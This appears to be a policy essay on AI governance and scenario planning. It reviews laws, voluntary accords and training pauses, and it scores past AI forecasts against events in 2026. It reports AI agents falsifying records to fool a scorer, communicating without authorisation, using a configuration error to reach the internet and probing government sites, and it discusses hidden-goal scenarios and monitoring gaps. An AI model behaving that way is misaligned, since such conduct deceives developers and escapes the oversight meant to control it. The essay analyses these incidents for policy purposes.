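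Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack because of how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. The law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack is not known to have caused either. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did try to falsify records, though mainly to fool an automatic scorer.

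Laws that apply when a company puts a model on the market may also not cover systems that it uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the attack. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The superintelligence bill would turn an indicator into a legal trigger by banning developers from building any system with one of the precursor traits, even if it had done no harm. This would let the government act early, but only if the list separates dangerous systems from ordinary ones. Reason, an American magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would outlaw AI that already exists. If so, the trigger would apply as soon as the bill became law and would give no warning.

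### The White House accord

The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed an accord on AI safety, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the arrangement. The controls should prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.

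The accord creates no new legal requirements, so a company that ignored it might lose its reputation but would not break the law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The value of the outside audits would depend on how much access the auditors got.

The accord's title can also confuse readers. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord covers models that companies already run. Two months later, OpenAI used "superintelligence" to mean systems far beyond human ability.

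### A proposed limit on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the limits could change as safeguards and human abilities improved. The first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

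OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If it improved to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4. Developers can calculate perplexity with little computation, and more capable models generally have lower perplexity.

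Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at acting as an agent without improving its predictions of text.

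Kaplan's last point is especially relevant to control because a limit on perplexity might not have affected the teamwork training that OpenAI blames for its agents' unauthorised communication in July. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations, so the disagreement is partly about how much weight to give perplexity.

### Training pauses that companies carried out

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security reports that the company acted after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. In August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

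A second pause followed in September. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI later said that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

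OpenAI says this pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That would mean it began around 20 September, although Condon dates the decision to the 25th. The pause is well established, but outsiders could not check whether the condition for ending it had been met, because OpenAI alone decided when it was confident.

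ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights first, and may wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

These decisions show that companies can still halt their own training, though doing so lets competitors gain ground. In METR's latest results, the length of the tasks that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a rival that kept working would increase the length by about 7% during an 11-day pause and about 30% in six weeks. The actual disadvantage would be smaller, because a company can continue other research while one kind of training is on hold. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive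 disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) agrees that companies should slow down but considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI improves itself. He suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

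The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast each model could otherwise build its successor. If that took 30 days, there would be about 12 generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about eight, and a 90-day wait to about three. The wait would help only if people used it to examine the new model and could block its use when they found a problem.

American legislation of this kind faces political resistance. Condon reports that Trump believes fears about AI are overblown and said the US would not be "putting on brakes" while it leads China. But Trump had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

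### Do catastrophe stories distort policy?

Some researchers think that planning for catastrophe is itself harmful. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and not much discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They argue that stories of catastrophe draw attention away from harms that AI already causes or supports, such as monopolies and the policing of vulnerable groups. They also say that alarming claims bring political power and investment to the people who make them.

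GO-Science's scenarios partly support this criticism. None is largely favourable, and when GO-Science showed them to members of the public, people found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. Policymakers who read only such scenarios could easily overestimate the chance of disaster.

Bareis and colleagues have weaker evidence that catastrophe stories control policy. They cite, for example, SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing, but the governor vetoed it. They also argue that Trump's ties to Elon Musk, and Vice President JD Vance's to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, brought such ideas to the centre of American policy. Trump's refusal to slow AI down suggests that these ideas have had limited influence on that policy.

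The review is also a poor guide to the scenario sets that governments use. It covers only peer-reviewed papers found in a search on 27 September 2024, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. The search took place almost two years before the incidents of 2026.

In their account of the Ottawa workshop, Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to consider what would follow if an unlikely scenario occurred, which does not require believing that it will. They also argue that governments will not win public confidence in AI by dismissing its risks. These are good arguments for scenario planning, but they do not show how a government should divide its money between a possible catastrophe and biased decisions that are harming people now.

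The charge of self-interest is more serious when companies help write the rules. ANI reports that critics of Amodei's proposals fear regulation could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over standards. If complying with a law cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue from a company earning $10 billion and half from one earning $10 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies from some duties, as SB 53 does with its $500 million threshold, but a small company might also build a dangerous system.

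A company's warning can be true even if the company benefits from giving it. OpenAI may benefit from rules that burden its competitors, but Hugging Face, which had nothing to gain from being attacked, disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did.

Bareis and colleagues want policymakers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how institutions use and depend on AI. That would help people who worry about losing control gradually. A government that followed this advice would check who owns the software its hospitals rely on, what that software is allowed to do, and whether staff could still work without it.

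## How well scenarios have anticipated events

Planners can now check some older scenarios against what happened. A set of scenarios can fail its users if events fall outside everything it describes, or if it leads them to watch for the wrong signs. It cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can, because its writers do not say which future they expect.

A set of scenarios passes the coverage test too easily if readers check one factor at a time. GO-Science described opposite extremes for each of its five uncertainties, so almost any outcome lies between them. A set deserves more credit if one of its scenarios combines the outcomes that occurred. GO-Science's 2024 scenarios describe 2030, so comparing them with events up to late 2026 gives only an interim result.

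### The UK scenarios three years on

AI capability has advanced faster than most of the scenarios allowed for. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a system that can work on one task for days or weeks appears only as 2030 approaches, and in "Unpredictable Advanced AI" the breakthrough in agents comes in the late 2020s. By November 2026, METR had found that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. "AI Disappoints" already looks very unlikely. In that scenario, systems still struggle with multi-step work in 2030, and investors have moved on to fusion and quantum computing. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July.

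Access is harder to score because both ends of the axis came true. A few American companies have the strongest models and keep some of them to themselves. But models that anyone can download have not faded, though the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted they would. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) calls this the essay's clearest miss. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, cites an analysis that puts Chinese models only about four months behind, though the group suspects the true gap is larger. GO-Science's experts had expected open models to catch up mainly if progress slowed.

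The scenarios correctly anticipated some safety problems. "Knife's Edge" warned that a system may recognise when it is being tested, and "Unpredictable Advanced AI" warned of agents that hijack other people's computing power.

People use AI much less than its capability would suggest. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey by the consultancy PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 and has had no large effect on GDP or employment. This is far from "Knife's Edge", which scores 5 for use, and closer to "Unpredictable Advanced AI", where skilled workers and start-ups adopt the new tools well before everyone else.

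Cooperation between countries is limited, as in all five scenarios. A score of about 2 out of 5 seems fair, even counting the US-China agreement to share information about AI dangers.

Late 2026 therefore combines the agents described in one scenario with the closed frontier models and doubtful tests described in another, while most people's working lives have changed less than in either. GO-Science had said the real future would probably mix elements of all five scenarios. That is reasonable, but officials stress-test a policy against one scenario at a time, and none of the five combines tightly held models with poor safety. OpenAI had that combination before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

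Officials who relied on GO-Science's scenarios would also have looked for danger in the wrong place, watching public releases with no reason to look inside OpenAI's own tests. GO-Science treated testing as a safeguard, to use before and after a model's release. In its most dangerous scenario for misuse and accidents, the serious harm begins when developers release open models to the public.

GO-Science gave each scenario a few turning points in 2025. One for "Wild West" was that authoritarian states would start selling cheap, capable AI products around the world, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did roughly that in January 2025. "Knife's Edge" depended on a major breakthrough in how models are designed. Todd instead credits progress to four methods already in use by early 2025: training on more data, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before answering, and software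 that turns them into agents. Anyone relying on the breakthrough as a sign of "Knife's Edge" would therefore have waited too long.

### Scoring *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to score because it gives dates and numbers for many of its claims. The table shows some results from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), with a later revenue figure from Todd.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
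|---|---|---|
| **Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025** | 85% | 74.5% |
| **Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025** | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| **Leading company worth $500 billion** | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| **Leading company's advantage over American rivals, late 2025** | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| **Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026** | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

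The AI Futures Project found that, overall, the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group got this figure by averaging by category, which it preferred because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

By August, the group had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. It had also dropped its older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, which makes the two estimates hard to compare. Dropping them could have moved the score either way, because the coding benchmark had been far behind schedule and computing power mostly on schedule. Single measures can also change quickly. Company valuations had been moving at 44% of the predicted pace, but one of the graders said in a discussion at Second Thoughts that they were about on trend a few months later.

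*AI 2027 tracker* (2026), by an outsider who works on AI adoption in Hamburg, scored 53 of the scenario's claims. As of spring 2026, it counted 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The first three groups total 27 claims, which can fairly be reported as 51% of all 53, 61% of the 44 that were testable, or 87% of the 31 that remain when the emerging ones are also excluded.

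In the story's decisive moment, a committee meets in October 2027, 30 months after publication, to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. If events continued at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, dividing 30 months by that pace would move the meeting to between January and November 2028. A delay of about a year at most would not help a government whose plans assume that nothing of the kind can happen before 2035.

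### Claims about capability and claims about control

These scores mostly concern what AI systems can do and what companies earn from them. The most important claim in *AI 2027* is that a system will secretly pursue its own goals while its developers depend on it. That part is set in 2027, so nobody can grade it yet. Even if the scenario is mostly right about the pace of progress, it could be completely wrong about control.

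Some of the earlier claims about control can be tested. In the 2025 part of the story, models flatter researchers and sometimes hide evidence of failure in rigged demonstrations, but shocking incidents in ordinary use have stopped. The AI Futures Project concedes a possible counterexample: xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted some of that behaviour, so it is unclear whether the incident counts as a counterexample.

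A prediction about security was less accurate. In the scenario, the leading company can protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled insiders by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project now thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have not reached that level of security, because they are not yet secure against current AI agents. If AI capabilities advance more slowly than in the scenario, developers should have more time to prepare, but they lose that advantage if their defences are also late.

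According to the tracker, risks have tended to arrive before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself about a year before a system in the story could. But finding flaws is also a capability, so it would be more accurate to say that hacking ability came early while several other abilities came late.

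The attack on Hugging Face happened 15 months before the story's committee meets. It supports the claim that agents will knowingly break rules to reach a goal, but gives much weaker support to the claim about a hidden long-term plan, since the agents were only trying to get a good test score.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events and concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months.

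| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics** | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| **LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test** | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| **METR's 80% time horizon** | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| **Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic** | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
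| **AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics** | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters, but his forecast for the FrontierMath result was still more than three years too late. One reason he gives is that progress on such tests is steady on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 2% to 4% counts as much as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points will guess far too low. He had also hesitated to believe that the faster progress since 2024 would last.

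Not all shorter-term forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which people predicted test scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking, which is a skill that could help a system break out of its test environment. They underestimated that score by 20 percentage points.

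Many forecasters were also overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. For a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be.

Scenario sets with slow time scales need revising given these results. The hospital plan in the previous section, with funding for training in 2027 and drills in 2029, would come too late if highly autonomous systems arrived in 2027. But most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on employment by now, so it would be a mistake to speed up every part of a scenario. A better set would have capability advance quickly while adoption lags, and would include the possibility that adoption suddenly catches up.

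### Vivid stories and old ones

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break would occur. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events cannot be more likely together than either is alone.

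The effect grows with the length of the story. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described its authors' single most likely path, which was faster than their median forecast. Even the most likely path can be improbable. GO-Science made its scenarios more vivid with AI-generated pictures, including one of frustrated doctors during a cyberattack on a hospital. Pictures help busy officials remember a scenario, but they are not evidence of whether it will happen.

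Scenarios also become outdated quickly. One of GO-Science's main examples of an autonomous agent was Auto-GPT, a program that users said often got stuck in a loop of questions and answers. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that the best systems' time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast of the same measure was clearly too conservative by early March.

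Regular revision helps. The AI Futures Project plans to keep updating its forecasts, and the scorecard for *Situational Awareness* lists in advance the evidence that would change each verdict. Regular revision is harder for a government, which may have spent months getting departments to agree on a set of scenarios and will not want to reopen it every quarter. It could keep the stories and revise only the dates and the list of signs.

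### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

In the best-known success for scenarios, planners at the oil company Shell described a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. This is weak evidence that scenarios help, because companies that used them and did badly have had less reason to publicise their results, and nobody knows how Shell would have done without scenarios.

Few controlled experiments have tested whether scenarios help. The management researcher Paul Schoemaker found in the early 1990s that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios, which is useful if people are as overconfident as Carlini's respondents. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning made management students less swayed by how a choice was worded. These improvements are real, but student exercises differ greatly from a ministry's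 decision about whether to let an agent run a benefits system. A stronger test would give scenarios to randomly chosen government teams and compare how well their plans and those of other teams held up years later.

In January 2024 the UK government's GO-Science warned about agents that hijack other people's computers, yet AISI, part of the same government, ran its July 2026 tests with open internet access and no live monitoring. The people who designed those tests may never have read the scenarios, and if so, better scenarios would not have changed the tests.
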